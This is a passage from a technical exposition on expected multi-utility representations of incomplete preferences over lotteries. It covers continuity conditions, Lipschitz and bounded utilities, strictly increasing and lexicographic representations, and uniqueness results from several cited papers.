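Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also asked whether their theorem has an analogue for simple lotteries over an arbitrary set Z of prizes. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti answers this for sequentially continuous preferences, which respect the limits of weakly convergent sequences. If Z is countable, every strongly independent, sequentially continuous preorder has a family of expected utilities. If Z is uncountable, some do not. (With full closedness in the weak topology, the family exists for every Z, as the previous section showed.)

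For a strongly independent preorder, sequential continuity is equivalent to mixture continuity, even though it looks stronger. This is because a weakly convergent sequence of simple lotteries involves only finitely many prizes altogether.

Suppose instead that p_n converges weakly to p and that the lotteries p₁, p₂, … together involve infinitely many prizes. Any finite number of these lotteries involves only finitely many prizes, so new prizes must keep appearing. We can choose a subsequence q₁, q₂, … in which each q_k gives positive probability to some prize z_k that has probability 0 in p and in q₁ to q_{k−1}. Define a utility function by

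u(z_k) = k/q_k(z_k),

and let u be 0 for all other prizes. The prize z_k alone contributes k to the expected utility of q_k, and no prize contributes a negative amount. So the expected utilities of the q_k grow without limit, while that of p is 0. This contradicts weak convergence, which requires expected utilities to converge for every utility function, however fast it grows.

Suppose that p_n ≽ q_n for every n, and that p_n and q_n converge weakly to p and q. All these lotteries have prizes in a single finite set. Mixture continuity and strong independence imply that ≽ has a multi-representation on lotteries over that set, so p ≽ q. Conversely, sequential continuity implies mixture continuity, because the mixtures x(1/n)y converge weakly to y.

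Leonetti's positive theorem therefore follows from the theorem for countable dimension, and the ticket preference is already a counterexample for uncountable Z. Leonetti mentions McCarthy and colleagues' example as a simpler negative result for a different continuity condition, and constructs a more elaborate example for sequences.

When Z is an uncountable compact metric space, these counterexamples also cannot be extended to preferences over Borel lotteries whose graphs are closed in the narrow topology. If such an extension existed, continuous utilities would represent both it and the original counterexample.

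### How the choice of topology determines the utilities

Leonetti shows that several of these theorems follow the same scheme. Each uses a vector space W of utility functions such that any two different lotteries have different expected values for some function in W. The space containing the cone has the coarsest topology in which the expected value of every function in W is continuous. Any continuous linear functional must be 0 wherever some finite list of functions from W all have expected value 0, so it is a linear combination of those expected values. The continuous linear functionals are therefore exactly the expected utilities from W. By the separating hyperplane theorem, the cone is closed in this topology if and only if some set of utilities from W represents the preference.

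A smaller W makes convergence easier, so closedness is a stronger condition on the preference, and the theorem gives better-behaved utilities. The hard part is finding a condition on rankings of lotteries that makes the cone closed.

#### Bounded utilities

For simple lotteries, a natural condition uses only probabilities. If p_n ≽ q_n for every n, and the probabilities of each prize under p_n and q_n converge to its probabilities under the simple lotteries p and q, respectively, then p ≽ q. For countable Z, Leonetti proves that a strongly independent preorder satisfies an equivalent condition if and only if bounded utilities represent it.

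The result also holds for uncountable Z. Let the norm of a vector v be the sum of |v(z)| over all prizes z. If p_n converges to p prize by prize, then p_n eventually puts almost all its probability on the finitely many prizes in p, so the norm of p_n − p tends to 0. The previous section's argument for simple lotteries then shows that the cone is closed in this norm. The separating functionals are continuous in the norm, so the corresponding utilities are bounded.

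The condition excludes some ordinary preferences. For every n, a risk-neutral person prefers a 1/n chance of $2n to $1 for certain. As n grows, the probability of winning tends to 0, so the condition would require this person to rank $0 at least as high as $1.

#### Utilities that vary on countably many prizes

Leonetti also considers a topology in which a vector is small if each entry v(z) is below some threshold h(z), which can differ across prizes. The continuous functionals correspond to utilities that are nonzero on at most countably many prizes. The cone is closed in this topology exactly when such utilities represent the preference.

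The preprint instead states the theorem with a condition on convergent lotteries, which is too weak when Z is uncountable. First-order stochastic dominance on simple lotteries over $0 to $100 is a counterexample. Dominance satisfies the condition because, if simple lotteries converge to a simple lottery in this topology, the chance of winning more than any given sum also converges. But every utility in a family that represents dominance must be increasing. If such a utility is positive at some sum below $100, it is also positive at all larger sums, of which there are uncountably many. By the same reasoning, it cannot be negative at any sum above $0. So it is 0 strictly between $0 and $100, and the family would make $40 and $60 indifferent.

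The following example shows how the cone can fail to be closed. Let p give a ½ chance of $40 and spread the other ½ thinly over many sums between $70 and $80. Let q give a ½ chance of $60 and spread the other ½ thinly over many sums between $20 and $30. Then p dominates q. As we spread the probability over more and more suitable sums, the spread parts converge to zero in this topology, so p − q converges to ½(δ₄₀ − δ₆₀), where δₓ is the lottery that gives $x for sure. A closed cone would therefore require $40 to be at least as good as $60. A condition on convergent lotteries does not apply here, because p and q do not converge to lotteries.

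#### Continuous utilities without an upper limit

In the narrow topology, closedness also forces utilities to be bounded when the space of prizes is not compact. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, proves that complete preferences over simple lotteries satisfy independence and have a closed graph exactly when there is a bounded, continuous utility function. Boundedness excludes √x and log x on unlimited sums of money. Ok and Weaver point out that it excludes risk aversion altogether if gains and losses are both unlimited, because a concave function on the whole real line is unbounded unless it is constant.

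Hosoya solves this by requiring closedness on one part of the prize space at a time. There must be closed sets X₁, X₂, … that together cover the prize space, with each set inside the interior of the next. For each X_n, the graph of the preference relation must be closed when restricted to lotteries whose prizes all lie in X_n. If prizes are nonnegative sums of money, X_n could be the interval from $0 to $n. For complete preferences over simple lotteries, this condition and independence are necessary and sufficient for an expected-utility representation with a continuous utility function, bounded or not.

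*On the existence of expected multi-utility representations* (Evren, 2008) extends the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok to σ-compact metric spaces, such as the real line, by restricting the lotteries to those with compact support. Each lottery over money then has a largest and a smallest possible prize, so every continuous utility has a finite expected value, even if it is unbounded. When the preorder is bounded, Evren extends the result to all probability measures on the prize space. According to Ok and Weaver, the original theorem no longer guarantees continuous utilities if separability replaces compactness.

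#### Lipschitz utilities

Requiring compact support excludes normal and exponential distributions, which are common in finance. Ok and Weaver include them by limiting how steep the utilities can be. Each utility u must be Lipschitz, meaning that |u(x) − u(y)| is at most some constant times the distance between x and y. The options are all Borel lotteries on a separable metric space under which every Lipschitz function has a finite expected value. For money, these are the lotteries with a finite mean.

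Let W(p, q) be the Wasserstein distance between two lotteries, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn p into q. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, it is also the largest difference in expected value between p and q under functions whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Ok and Weaver call a preorder Lipschitz if, whenever q ≽ p is false, there is a number K > 0 such that

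q′λq ≽ p′λp is also false whenever λ < K/(K + W(p′, q′)),

for all p′ and q′. So a small chance of getting q′ instead of p′ cannot create the missing ranking, and the chance required depends on how far apart p′ and q′ are.

For stochastic dominance, let p be $50 for certain and q the coin toss between $0 and $100. The increasing function min(x, 50) has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives p an advantage of 50 − 25 = 25, so we can take K = 25. If p′ and q′ are $75 apart, q′λq cannot dominate p′λp for any λ below 25/(25 + 75) = ¼. The same reasoning works for every unranked or reversed pair, because the ramps are Lipschitz.

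Ok and Weaver prove that a preorder is Lipschitz and strongly independent if and only if a family of Lipschitz utilities represents it. The Lipschitz condition gives a direct proof that the cone C is closed. Suppose q ≽ p is false, so q − p is outside C. Let the size of a vector β(q′ − p′) be βW(p′, q′), and suppose that adding such a vector of size less than K to q − p gives a vector in C. Dividing the sum by 1 + β then gives q′λq ≽ p′λp with λ = β/(1 + β). But βW(p′, q′) < K puts λ below the limit in the definition, which is a contradiction. So C contains no vector within distance K of q − p. The separating functionals are continuous for this distance, and Ok and Weaver use the fact that every such functional is the expected value of a Lipschitz function. The proof does not require the prize space to be compact or the utilities to be bounded.

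The result also covers multidimensional prizes. Ok and Weaver use ramp functions that increase with distance from a set of worse prizes to show that the usual multivariate stochastic orders are Lipschitz.

Some familiar utilities violate the Lipschitz condition even on a compact space. The function √x is continuous on the interval from $0 to $100, so the preference it represents has a closed graph in the narrow topology, but its slope is unbounded near $0. Take p = $1, q = $0, p′ = $0 and q′ = $ε. With weight λ on q′ and p′, the ranking q′λq ≽ p′λp holds once λ/(1 − λ) reaches 1/√ε. The condition requires the ranking to fail whenever λ/(1 − λ) < K/ε. When ε is small enough, K/ε exceeds 1/√ε, so the preference violates the condition. This preference does not seem irrational. The person cares a great deal about the first few cents, and the condition limits how much a small difference in money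 can matter relative to its size.

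## Choosing the family: strictly increasing functions, size and uniqueness

If a preference has a multi-representation, it has many, because adding averages or positive multiples of functions already in the family doesn't change the preference it represents. These families differ in size and in how well their members guide choice.

### Choosing by maximizing one function

Under ordinary dominance on the plane, (1, 1) is strictly better than (1, 0). The two coordinate functions represent dominance, but the first coordinate equals 1 for both options, so someone who chooses between them by maximizing it may pick (1, 0). The sum of the coordinates is 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so maximizing the sum always leads to (1, 1).

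A function u is strictly increasing if u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x ≽ y, and u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y. The sum satisfies both conditions. The first coordinate satisfies only the first, so it is merely increasing. If z maximizes a strictly increasing function over a set of options, then z is undominated, meaning that nothing in the set is strictly better than z, because a strictly better option would have a higher value.

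Maximizing strictly increasing linear functions can miss an undominated option. None of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) dominates another. A strictly increasing linear function has the form ax + by with a and b positive, and its value at (0.4, 0.4) is at most 0.8 times the larger of a and b. Its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a and b, so one of these options always has a higher value than (0.4, 0.4), and no such function selects (0.4, 0.4).

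Allowing mixtures removes this example, because (0.5, 0.5) dominates (0.4, 0.4), but does not fully solve the problem. On the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, the point (1, 0) is undominated, since every other point has a smaller first coordinate. The only nonconstant linear functions with their maximum there are positive multiples of the first coordinate, which are not strictly increasing.

The problem with the disc comes from its round edge. In 1962 Aumann stated that every undominated point of a polytope, the set of all mixtures of finitely many options, maximizes some strictly increasing linear function. He corrected this in 1964. The theorem is false under his weak continuity condition, but true if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under stronger forms of the condition. He published another corrigendum to the paper in 2019.

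In three dimensions, an undominated option may not maximize any strictly increasing linear function. Let R be the set of points at height z = 1 within distance 1 of the segment from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1). Its top edge is flat from (0, 1, 1) to d = (1, 1, 1), where it runs smoothly into a semicircle. Let the gains be all nonnegative multiples of points in R, except the positive multiples of d. The option 0 is then undominated on the segment from 0 to d. Any strictly increasing linear L with its maximum there at 0 has L(d) ≤ 0. Since L is positive on gains arbitrarily close to d, L(d) = 0. L must then be a positive multiple of z − y, because R has only one tangent line at d. But z − y is also 0 at the strict gain (0, 1, 1), so it is not strictly increasing.

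In finite dimension, mixture continuity (MC) prevents this. We treat indifferent options as identical and let z be undominated in a polytope. The directions from z into the polytope generate a closed cone T that meets the positive cone C only at 0. The mixtures of unit vectors in C form a compact convex set that does not meet T. A separating linear functional is therefore positive on every strict gain and at most 0 on T.

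#### Functions that do not preserve mixtures

Economists call a strictly increasing function, linear or not, a Richter–Peleg representation. In *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, Gorno and Monteiro (2021) show that if a preorder has such a representation, then for every set A of options it has one whose maximizers over A are exactly the undominated options in A.

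A short construction proves this. Let v be a strictly increasing function, rescaled so that its values lie strictly between 0 and 1. Define a new function with the value

- 2 + v(x) if x is strictly better than some undominated option in A;
- 3/2 if x is undominated in A, or indifferent to an option that is;
- v(x) otherwise.

These cases do not overlap, and a strictly better option always gets a higher value. Within A, the undominated options get 3/2 and all others get less than 1.

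The function has to depend on A. In the three-prize example, m is unranked against both the gamble with a 0.5 chance of g and the gamble with a 0.55 chance. A function that worked for every set would have to give m the same value as each gamble, so it would give both gambles the same value, although one is strictly better.

### When a single strictly increasing function exists

From here on, "strictly increasing function" means one that also preserves mixtures, unless stated otherwise. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Aumann proved in 1962 that such a function always exists in finite dimension under strong independence and the milder condition he used in place of mixture continuity. He also showed that it may not exist in uncountable dimension. Kannai gave his countable-dimensional example a year later.

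Here is a simple example of such a failure. The prizes are a status quo o, two prizes p and a, and tickets t₂, t₃, t₄ and so on. The person prefers p to o. For every k ≥ 2 and every positive ε up to ½, they also prefer the following lottery to p:

a with probability 1/k, t_k with probability ε, and o otherwise.

All their other comparisons follow from these. Suppose u is strictly increasing and u(o) = 0. Then u(a)/k + εu(t_k) > u(p) for every ε, so letting ε go to 0 gives u(a)/k ≥ u(p). Letting k grow then gives 0 ≥ u(p), which contradicts p ≻ o.

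The preference nevertheless satisfies Aumann's condition. Suppose that xαy ≻ z for every α > 0, but z ≻ y. A better lottery never gives any ticket a lower probability. Letting α go to 0 therefore shows that y gives each ticket at least as high a probability as z does, and z ≻ y implies the reverse. So y and z give each ticket the same probability, and z differs from y only by giving p a higher probability and o a lower one.

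Let N be the highest number on any ticket in x, y or z. With only these tickets, the person gives up at most N units of probability of p for each unit of probability of a they gain. As α goes to 0, the gain in the probability of a from z to xαy goes to 0, so the loss in the probability of p must also go to 0. But that loss tends to the fixed amount by which z's chance of p exceeds y's, which is a contradiction.

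Mixture continuity rules out this preference. It requires the person to accept a 1/k chance of a, without any ticket, in exchange for p. Since this holds for every k, it then requires o ≽ p. Aumann's condition does not add these intermediate rankings, so there is no conflict.

### Countable families and weighted sums

McCarthy and colleagues show that, under mixture continuity, countable dimension is enough for a strictly increasing function to exist. Their proof first shows that any multi-representation U contains one with at most max(ℵ₀, dim M) functions, where ℵ₀ is the number of whole numbers.

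In finite dimension, countably many functions from U are enough. For each vector outside C, some function in U has a linear part that is negative at that vector and on a small ball around it. Inside this ball, we can choose a smaller one that still contains the vector and has a rational radius and a centre with rational coordinates. There are only countably many of these smaller balls, and we need to keep only one function for each.

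When the dimension is infinite, we repeat the selection for the span of each finite set of basis vectors. Every vector lies in one of these spans because it is a combination of finitely many basis vectors. An infinite basis has as many finite subsets as elements, so the total number of functions is at most the dimension.

Now suppose the dimension is countable. Let b₁, b₂, … be a basis of V and let L₁, L₂, … be the linear parts of a countable family. Divide each L_i by a large enough number that |L_i(b_j)| ≤ 1 whenever j ≤ i, and define

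L = ½L₁ + ¼L₂ + ⅛L₃ + …

Any vector v involves only finitely many basis vectors, so from some i onwards |L_i(v)| is at most the sum of the absolute values of v's coefficients. The series therefore converges. If v is a strict gain, no L_i(v) is negative and at least one is positive, so L(v) > 0. For the three prizes, a weighted sum of this kind puts m strictly between 0.3 and 0.7.

Aumann's theorem for finite dimensions follows from this construction. Suppose C satisfies his condition but may not be closed. Its closure has a countable representing family, and the weighted sum L is positive on every v in the closure unless −v is in the closure too. It remains to show that −v is outside the closure when v is a strict gain.

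Suppose that −v is in the closure of C, and choose w in the relative interior of C. Every point of the segment from −v to w other than −v is also in the relative interior. If one of these points were not a strict gain, C would be a subspace and there would be no strict gains. So these points are all strict gains, and by Aumann's condition their limit −v cannot be a strict loss. But −v is a strict loss, because v is a strict gain.

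#### How small a family can be

The size bound is sometimes far larger than the number of functions needed. For example, if there is one person for every real number, the welfare preference has uncountable dimension, but it can be represented by the sums over intervals with rational endpoints, of which there are only countably many.

The dimension also sets a lower limit on the size of the family. McCarthy and colleagues show that if no two different options are indifferent, an infinite family of κ functions can represent a preference only if the dimension is at most 2^κ. The argument is the same as for finite families, except that the space of all lists of κ numbers has dimension 2^κ. A countable family can therefore handle up to as many dimensions as there are real numbers.

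### Making every function strictly increasing

A multi-representation is strict if every function in it is strictly increasing. In such a family, x ≻ y exactly when every function gives x a higher value than y. The opening family for the three prizes is not strict because of the tie at a 0.3 chance of g.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that a strict multi-representation exists exactly when there is a multi-representation U and at least one strictly increasing, mixture-preserving function u′. To construct it, take all functions of the form

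u′ + nu, with u in U and n = 0, 1, 2, ….

Each of these is strictly increasing, because u′ is strictly increasing and nu never decreases when we move to a better option. To see that they represent the preference, suppose that

u′(x) + nu(x) ≥ u′(y) + nu(y)

for every n and every u. Dividing by n and letting n grow gives u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U, so x ≽ y. The converse holds because all the functions are increasing.

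For the three prizes, let u′ give m the value 0.5. If we rescale so that b has value 0 and g has value 1, the new functions give m the values

0.3 + 0.2/(n+1) and 0.7 − 0.2/(n+1).

These are 0.5, 0.4, 0.367, 0.35 and so on in one direction, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.633, 0.65 and so on in the other. No function reaches 0.3 or 0.7, but together the functions determine both limits.

No finite strict family can represent this preference. Each of its functions would give m a value above 0.3, and because the family is finite, one of these values would be the lowest, say 0.35. All the functions would then rank m at least as high as a gamble with a 0.34 chance of g, although the preference leaves the two unranked. Strictness can require infinitely many functions where two would otherwise be enough. But if U is already infinite, the strict family need not be larger.

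Both parts of the assumption are necessary. The committee that requires a gain for both members has a strictly increasing function, the sum of the coordinates, but no multi-representation. If the functions don't have to preserve mixtures, the assumption only needs to include a strictly increasing function. Gorno and Monteiro credit Alcantud and co-authors with showing in 2016 that if a preorder has one such function, a family of them represents it. The same conversion works because the functions that equal 1 on the upper set of an option and 0 elsewhere represent any preorder.

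### A chain that does not fit in the real line

In a space of countable dimension, a mixture continuous preference has both a multi-representation and a strictly increasing function, so it has a strict family. In every space of uncountable dimension, McCarthy and colleagues construct a preference that has a multi-representation but no strictly increasing function.

For simple lotteries, the example is a form of stochastic dominance. The prizes are numbered by the countable ordinals, which extend the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ω, ω + 1 and so on. There are uncountably many of them, but each has a next one and only countably many before it. Lower-numbered prizes are better, and x ≽ y if, for every countable ordinal α, x gives at least as high a chance as y of a prize numbered α or lower. These chances are mixture-preserving functions of the lottery, so the preference has a multi-representation.

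Suppose u is strictly increasing, and write u(α) for its value at the prize numbered α. Since each prize is strictly better than the next, the interval from u(α+1) to u(α) has positive length for every α. Intervals for different ordinals do not overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there would have to be uncountably many rational numbers, which is impossible.

Since this argument does not use mixtures, it shows that no strictly increasing function exists, mixture-preserving or not. Therefore no countable family represents the preference, because if u₁, u₂, … did, the sum of the functions arctan(u_i)/2^i would be strictly increasing, though not mixture-preserving. The dimension of the preference is the smallest uncountable cardinal, so the size bound is exact here.

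Stronger continuity conditions do not help, because closed upper and lower sets, and even a closed graph in the weak topology, follow from the multi-representation. Singleton domination does not help either. If we add a prize worse than all the others, the preference has a best and a worst option, but there is still no strictly increasing function from the chain of prizes to the real line.

A strictly increasing function can exist even with uncountably many prizes. For stochastic dominance over sums from $0 to $100, the expected amount of money is strictly increasing, although the dimension is uncountable. In the ordinal example, a strictly increasing function exists for any countable set of prizes, but no single function works for all the prizes at once.

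### Strict families of expected utilities

Closedness in the narrow topology is enough to guarantee a strict family. For Borel lotteries over a compact metric space of prizes, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a preference satisfying their axioms has a strictly increasing expected utility with a continuous utility function. McCarthy and colleagues report that Gorno used this function in 2017 to show that the preference has a multi-representation in which every expected utility is strictly increasing.

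The dimension may be uncountable here, but a countable family is still enough. The continuous functions on a compact metric space form a separable space, so any family U of continuous utilities has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close, uniformly over all prizes, to every function in U. This subset represents the same preference. We can rescale its functions u₁, u₂, … so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value, and then

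½u₁ + ¼u₂ + ⅛u₃ + …

is a continuous utility function whose expected value is strictly increasing. Adding multiples of the original utilities to it, as before, gives Gorno's result.

For stochastic dominance over $0 to $100, a ramp from the previous section that starts above $30 gives $20 and $30 the same value, so it is not strictly increasing. Adding the utility x fixes this. The sum x + n × ramp is strictly increasing, and as n grows, almost all its weight is on the ramp. Evren (2014) also obtained strictly increasing functions, but for a different kind of representation and under a continuity axiom based on open sets.

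### Which families represent the same preference

For a family U, let K(U) be the smallest convex cone of mixture-preserving functions that contains U and all constant functions and is closed in the topology of pointwise convergence. A function f belongs to K(U) if, for any finite list of options and any tolerance, some constant plus a finite sum of nonnegative multiples of functions in U is within that tolerance of f at every option on the list.

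McCarthy and colleagues prove that two families U and U′ represent the same preference if and only if K(U) = K(U′). The proof shows that K(U) contains exactly the mixture-preserving functions that are increasing for the preference U represents. The easy direction is that every function in K(U) is increasing, which holds because sums, nonnegative multiples and pointwise limits of increasing functions are increasing.

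For the other direction, suppose f is increasing but lies outside K(U). We can apply the separating hyperplane theorem again, this time in the space of functions. It gives a continuous linear functional F that is nonnegative on K(U) and negative at f. In this topology, F can depend on only finitely many values of a function, so it is a weighted sum of values at finitely many options. Because the functions preserve mixtures, we can combine the options with positive weights into one mixture x, and those with negative weights into another mixture y. This gives

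F(h) = λh(x) − μh(y),

with λ and μ nonnegative. F is nonnegative on both positive and negative constants, so λ = μ. Every u in U therefore satisfies u(x) ≥ u(y), which means that x ≽ y. But F(f) < 0 gives f(x) < f(y), although f is increasing.

The strict family for the three prizes shows why the theorem needs closed cones. It shares no function with the original family {(0, 0.3, 1), (0, 0.7, 1)}, and without taking limits it would generate neither of those functions. Similarly, step functions and ramps both represent stochastic dominance on simple lotteries. Ramps approach steps pointwise as they get steeper, and averages of steps approach ramps.

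*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* gives the corresponding theorem for utilities on countably many prizes. The version for bounded utilities takes all closures in the space of bounded functions.

#### A preference with no smallest family

In the 2017 preprint, McCarthy and colleagues use a circular cone to show how different two families can be. The cone consists of all vectors (x, y, z) with

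z ≥ 0 and z² ≥ x² + y².

The preprint omits the condition z ≥ 0, but without it the set would include a second cone below the origin and would not be convex. If (x, y) is a change of location and z is a change in money, this is the earlier example of moving for money.

For each angle θ, let

L_θ(x, y, z) = z − x cos θ − y sin θ.

This function subtracts one unit of money for each unit moved in the direction θ. Together, these functions represent the preference, but we do not need all of them. If a vector is outside the cone, L_θ is negative there for some θ and stays negative when θ changes slightly. Any set of angles that comes arbitrarily close to every angle is therefore enough.

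One suitable family uses all angles that are a rational number of degrees. Another adds √2 degrees to each of these angles. Both families are countable and share no function. Since the cone is round, no finite family is possible, so both have the smallest possible cardinality. But we can remove any function from either family, because the remaining angles still come arbitrarily close to the missing one. The same is true of every family that represents this preference, so there is no minimal family.

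None of these functions is strictly increasing, because L_θ is 0 at the strict gain (cos θ, sin θ, 1). The function z is strictly increasing, so the functions z + nL_θ form a strict family.

#### Uniqueness for finite families and complete preferences

Finite families are closer to unique. If the cone spans V, the function for each facet is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If it doesn't, only the functions' behaviour on the cone's span is unique in this sense. Suppose someone's only comparison is that m is at least as good as a gamble with a 0.3 chance of g and a 0.7 chance of b. The cone is then a single ray, and a smallest family consists of (0, 0.3, 1), its negative and a third function, which can be either (0, 1, 0) or (0, 1.3, 1). Both of these rank m above the gamble, but the first ranks g and b equally, while the second ranks g above b.

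If a single nonconstant function u represents the preference, K({u}) consists of the functions au + c with a ≥ 0. Any other single function that represents the preference must be one of these, with a > 0, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For an incomplete preference, uniqueness applies to the whole set of increasing functions. With three prizes, and with b fixed at 0 and g at 1, that set contains exactly the utility functions that give m a value from 0.3 to 0.7. The preference determines this range, but not which functions within it belong to the family or how many.

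## What remains when continuity or transitivity fails

The lexicographic order satisfies strong independence but has no multi-representation, because it violates mixture continuity. The same is true of the committee's rule that both members must gain. Majority voting over lotteries also satisfies strong independence, but it can violate transitivity. Utility functions can still represent all three relations if we combine or compare their values in other ways.

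### Lists of numbers instead of single numbers

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, drop both completeness and continuity. They prove that a preorder satisfies strong independence if and only if some mixture-preserving map into a preordered vector space represents it.

One such map is the earlier embedding, which sends x to x − x₀. We then rank the vectors using the positive cone C. If we treat vectors that differ by an indifferent change as identical, the vector space is partially ordered. But we must already know C to compare two vectors.

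A more concrete version uses lists of numbers, which we compare by the first entry in which they differ. The lexicographic order on the unit square is the simplest case. The map

u(x) = (x₁, x₂)

preserves mixtures because each coordinate does, and x ≽ y exactly when u(x) = u(y) or u(x) is larger at the first difference. As before, x₁ can be the chance of surviving an operation and x₂ the chance of a prize.

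We could replace the second entry by x₂ + 5x₁ or x₂ − 5x₁ without changing the ranking, since the added term is the same for both options whenever the second entry matters. By the uniqueness theorem of McCarthy and colleagues, every two-entry representation of this preference has the form

(ax₁ + k, bx₂ + cx₁ + l),

where a and b are positive and c, k and l can be any numbers. The second entry therefore contains no information about how the person values survival relative to the prize.

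Hausner and Wendel proved in 1952 that lists of this kind represent every complete order on a vector space that is compatible with addition and scaling and has no ties. McCarthy and colleagues extend this to complete, strongly independent preorders on any convex set. The shortest lists have one entry for each Archimedean class of strict gains, so they may need infinitely many entries. If the entries had positions …, −2, −1, 0, two lists could differ everywhere and have no first difference. To prevent this, the theorem requires the nonzero entries of each list to have well-ordered positions, meaning that any nonempty set of these positions has a first member.

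#### Completing an incomplete preference

For incomplete preferences, the proof uses complete extensions. An extension keeps every strict preference and indifference, and may rank pairs that were unranked. Any preorder has a complete extension, but the extension can violate independence. In the three-prize example, an extension might rank m above a 0.6 chance of g. Independence then requires m½b to be better than a 0.3 chance of g, but the extension might rank it below a 0.2 chance.

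Borie proved in 2016 that one can always keep independence when extending the preference to a complete one, and that x ≽ y exactly when every complete, strongly independent extension ranks x at least as high as y. McCarthy and colleagues give a shorter proof, which ranks one unranked pair at a time. If neither v nor −v is in the cone C and we want v to be a loss, we add −v to C. The new cone consists of all vectors w − λv with w in C and λ ≥ 0.

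The new cone does not contain v. If it did, (1 + λ)v would be in C for some λ ≥ 0, and so would v, which is false. Strict gains also remain strict. If w were a strict gain and −w were in the new cone, then λv = w + w′ for some w′ in C and λ ≥ 0. If λ > 0, then v is in C, which is again false. If λ = 0, then −w = w′ is in C, so w was not a strict gain. By Zorn's lemma, the process extends to all unranked pairs.

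Each complete extension has a lexicographic representation, so a preorder satisfies strong independence if and only if there is a family of mixture-preserving lexicographic functions such that x ≽ y exactly when f(x) is at least f(y) in the lexicographic order for every f in the family. For lotteries over n prizes, Borie showed that functions whose values are lists of n − 1 numbers are enough.

The committee's rule needs only two lists:

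(x₁, −x₂) and (x₂, −x₁).

A change that benefits both members raises the first entry of each list. A change that benefits the first member and leaves the second equally well off does not affect the first entry of the second list but lowers the next entry. So a change is acceptable under both lists only if both members gain or nothing changes. Each list breaks one member's ties against the other. The members may not have such spiteful preferences, so we should not assume that the functions in a lexicographic family describe anyone's actual values.

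Lexicographic functions also help with the ticket preference. The person does not rank the prize s and the status quo o, yet no real-valued, mixture-preserving function that respects their comparisons ranks o above s. The list

(total probability of the tickets, −probability of s)

does. Every lottery that the person accepts in exchange for o gives some chance of a ticket, so it beats o in the first entry. The options s and o tie there, and o is ahead in the second entry. The gap can therefore reflect a conflict of values after all, but one side of the conflict has to treat any chance of a ticket as more important than any loss from s.

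According to McCarthy and colleagues, every preorder can be represented by lexicographic lists of functions if the functions need not preserve mixtures. Strong independence makes it possible to choose functions that preserve mixtures.

#### Choosing with lexicographic functions

In the previous section, the point (1, 0) was undominated on the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 but did not maximize any strictly increasing linear function for ordinary dominance. It does maximize the lexicographic function (x, y), which also always gives strictly better options higher values.

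This works for every undominated option z in a convex set, whether or not the preference is continuous. Let T be the cone of directions from z to the other options in the set. T contains no strict gain, since z is undominated. Let D be the larger cone of all vectors c′ − t, with c′ in C and t in T. Every strict gain c in C is still strict in D. Otherwise −c would equal some c′ − t, so t = c + c′ would be a strict gain in T, which is impossible. Under the preference defined by D, z is at least as good as everything else in the set, and the same holds under any complete extension of that preference. The lexicographic function for such an extension therefore has its maximum over the set at z.

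Zorn's lemma does not, however, tell us how to find this function. A small family that represents the preference may also omit the function. For example, neither of the committee's two lists selects a point strictly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the edge of the disc, although all these points are undominated.

To defend giving up continuity, McCarthy and colleagues use an example in which x is a comfortable status quo, y is torture, and z is torture plus a dollar. If every chance of x instead of y, however small, is worth more than a dollar, then every mixture of x and y with a positive share of x is better than z. Mixture continuity would then require torture without the dollar to be at least as good as torture with it. The example is persuasive only if that premise is true. Someone who would take the dollar instead of a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of escape need not violate mixture continuity.

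### Open sets of better and worse options

The committee's rule can also have a simpler representation, with two ordinary utility functions, if strict preference requires every function to increase. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2014, develops this idea for Borel lotteries over a compact metric space of prizes. Besides transitivity and independence, Evren assumes that:

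- for every lottery q, the lotteries strictly better than q form an open set in the narrow topology, and so do those strictly worse;
- if lotteries better than q and lotteries worse than q both come arbitrarily close to p, then p ∼ q;
- at least one lottery is strictly better than another.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a compact set U of continuous utilities, all of which rank some lottery above some other, such that

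p ≻ q exactly when all functions u in U satisfy E_p[u] > E_q[u], and

p ∼ q exactly when all of them satisfy E_p[u] = E_q[u].

Compactness ensures that when every function gives p a higher expected utility than q, the differences in expected utility have a positive minimum. A small enough change to p or q then preserves the strict preference.

If U consists of the two functions for the three prizes, m and a 0.7 chance of g are unranked because they tie under one function, so the gamble is strictly better than m only when the chance of g exceeds 0.7. The set of chances that leave the two unranked now includes its endpoints, 0.3 and 0.7.

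Uniqueness is stronger here than for multi-representations. Suppose every utility function is rescaled to give two fixed lotteries, one strictly better than the other, expected utilities 1 and 0. Two compact sets then represent the same preference if and only if they have the same closed convex hull. A set's closed convex hull is the smallest closed convex set that contains it. For the three prizes, every such compact set must contain the functions that give m the values 0.3 and 0.7, and functions with values in between are optional. There is always a smallest set, even when the cone is round. In that case it has one function for each angle, because a compact set has to contain its limits.

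#### Finding every undominated lottery

Evren uses open sets mainly because they simplify choice. If U is convex, the undominated lotteries in a convex set are exactly those that maximize the expected value of some function in U. On the disc, the committee's rule leaves the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1) undominated, including both ends. Each point on the arc maximizes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights 1 and 0 at (1, 0). Maximizing the first coordinate alone is enough to make (1, 0) undominated, because a strict improvement always raises that coordinate.

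The usual multi-representation cannot use a compact family of strictly increasing functions unless the preference is complete or has no strict part. In the strict family for the three prizes, the values of m approached 0.3 and 0.7 but never reached them. Evren shows that no other family would have avoided this.

However, the committee may choose badly. On the unit square, (1, 0) is undominated under its rule even though (1, 1) is available and is better for one member and no worse for the other. Evren considers this drawback acceptable if one sees the theorem as an analytical tool and not as a normative statement.

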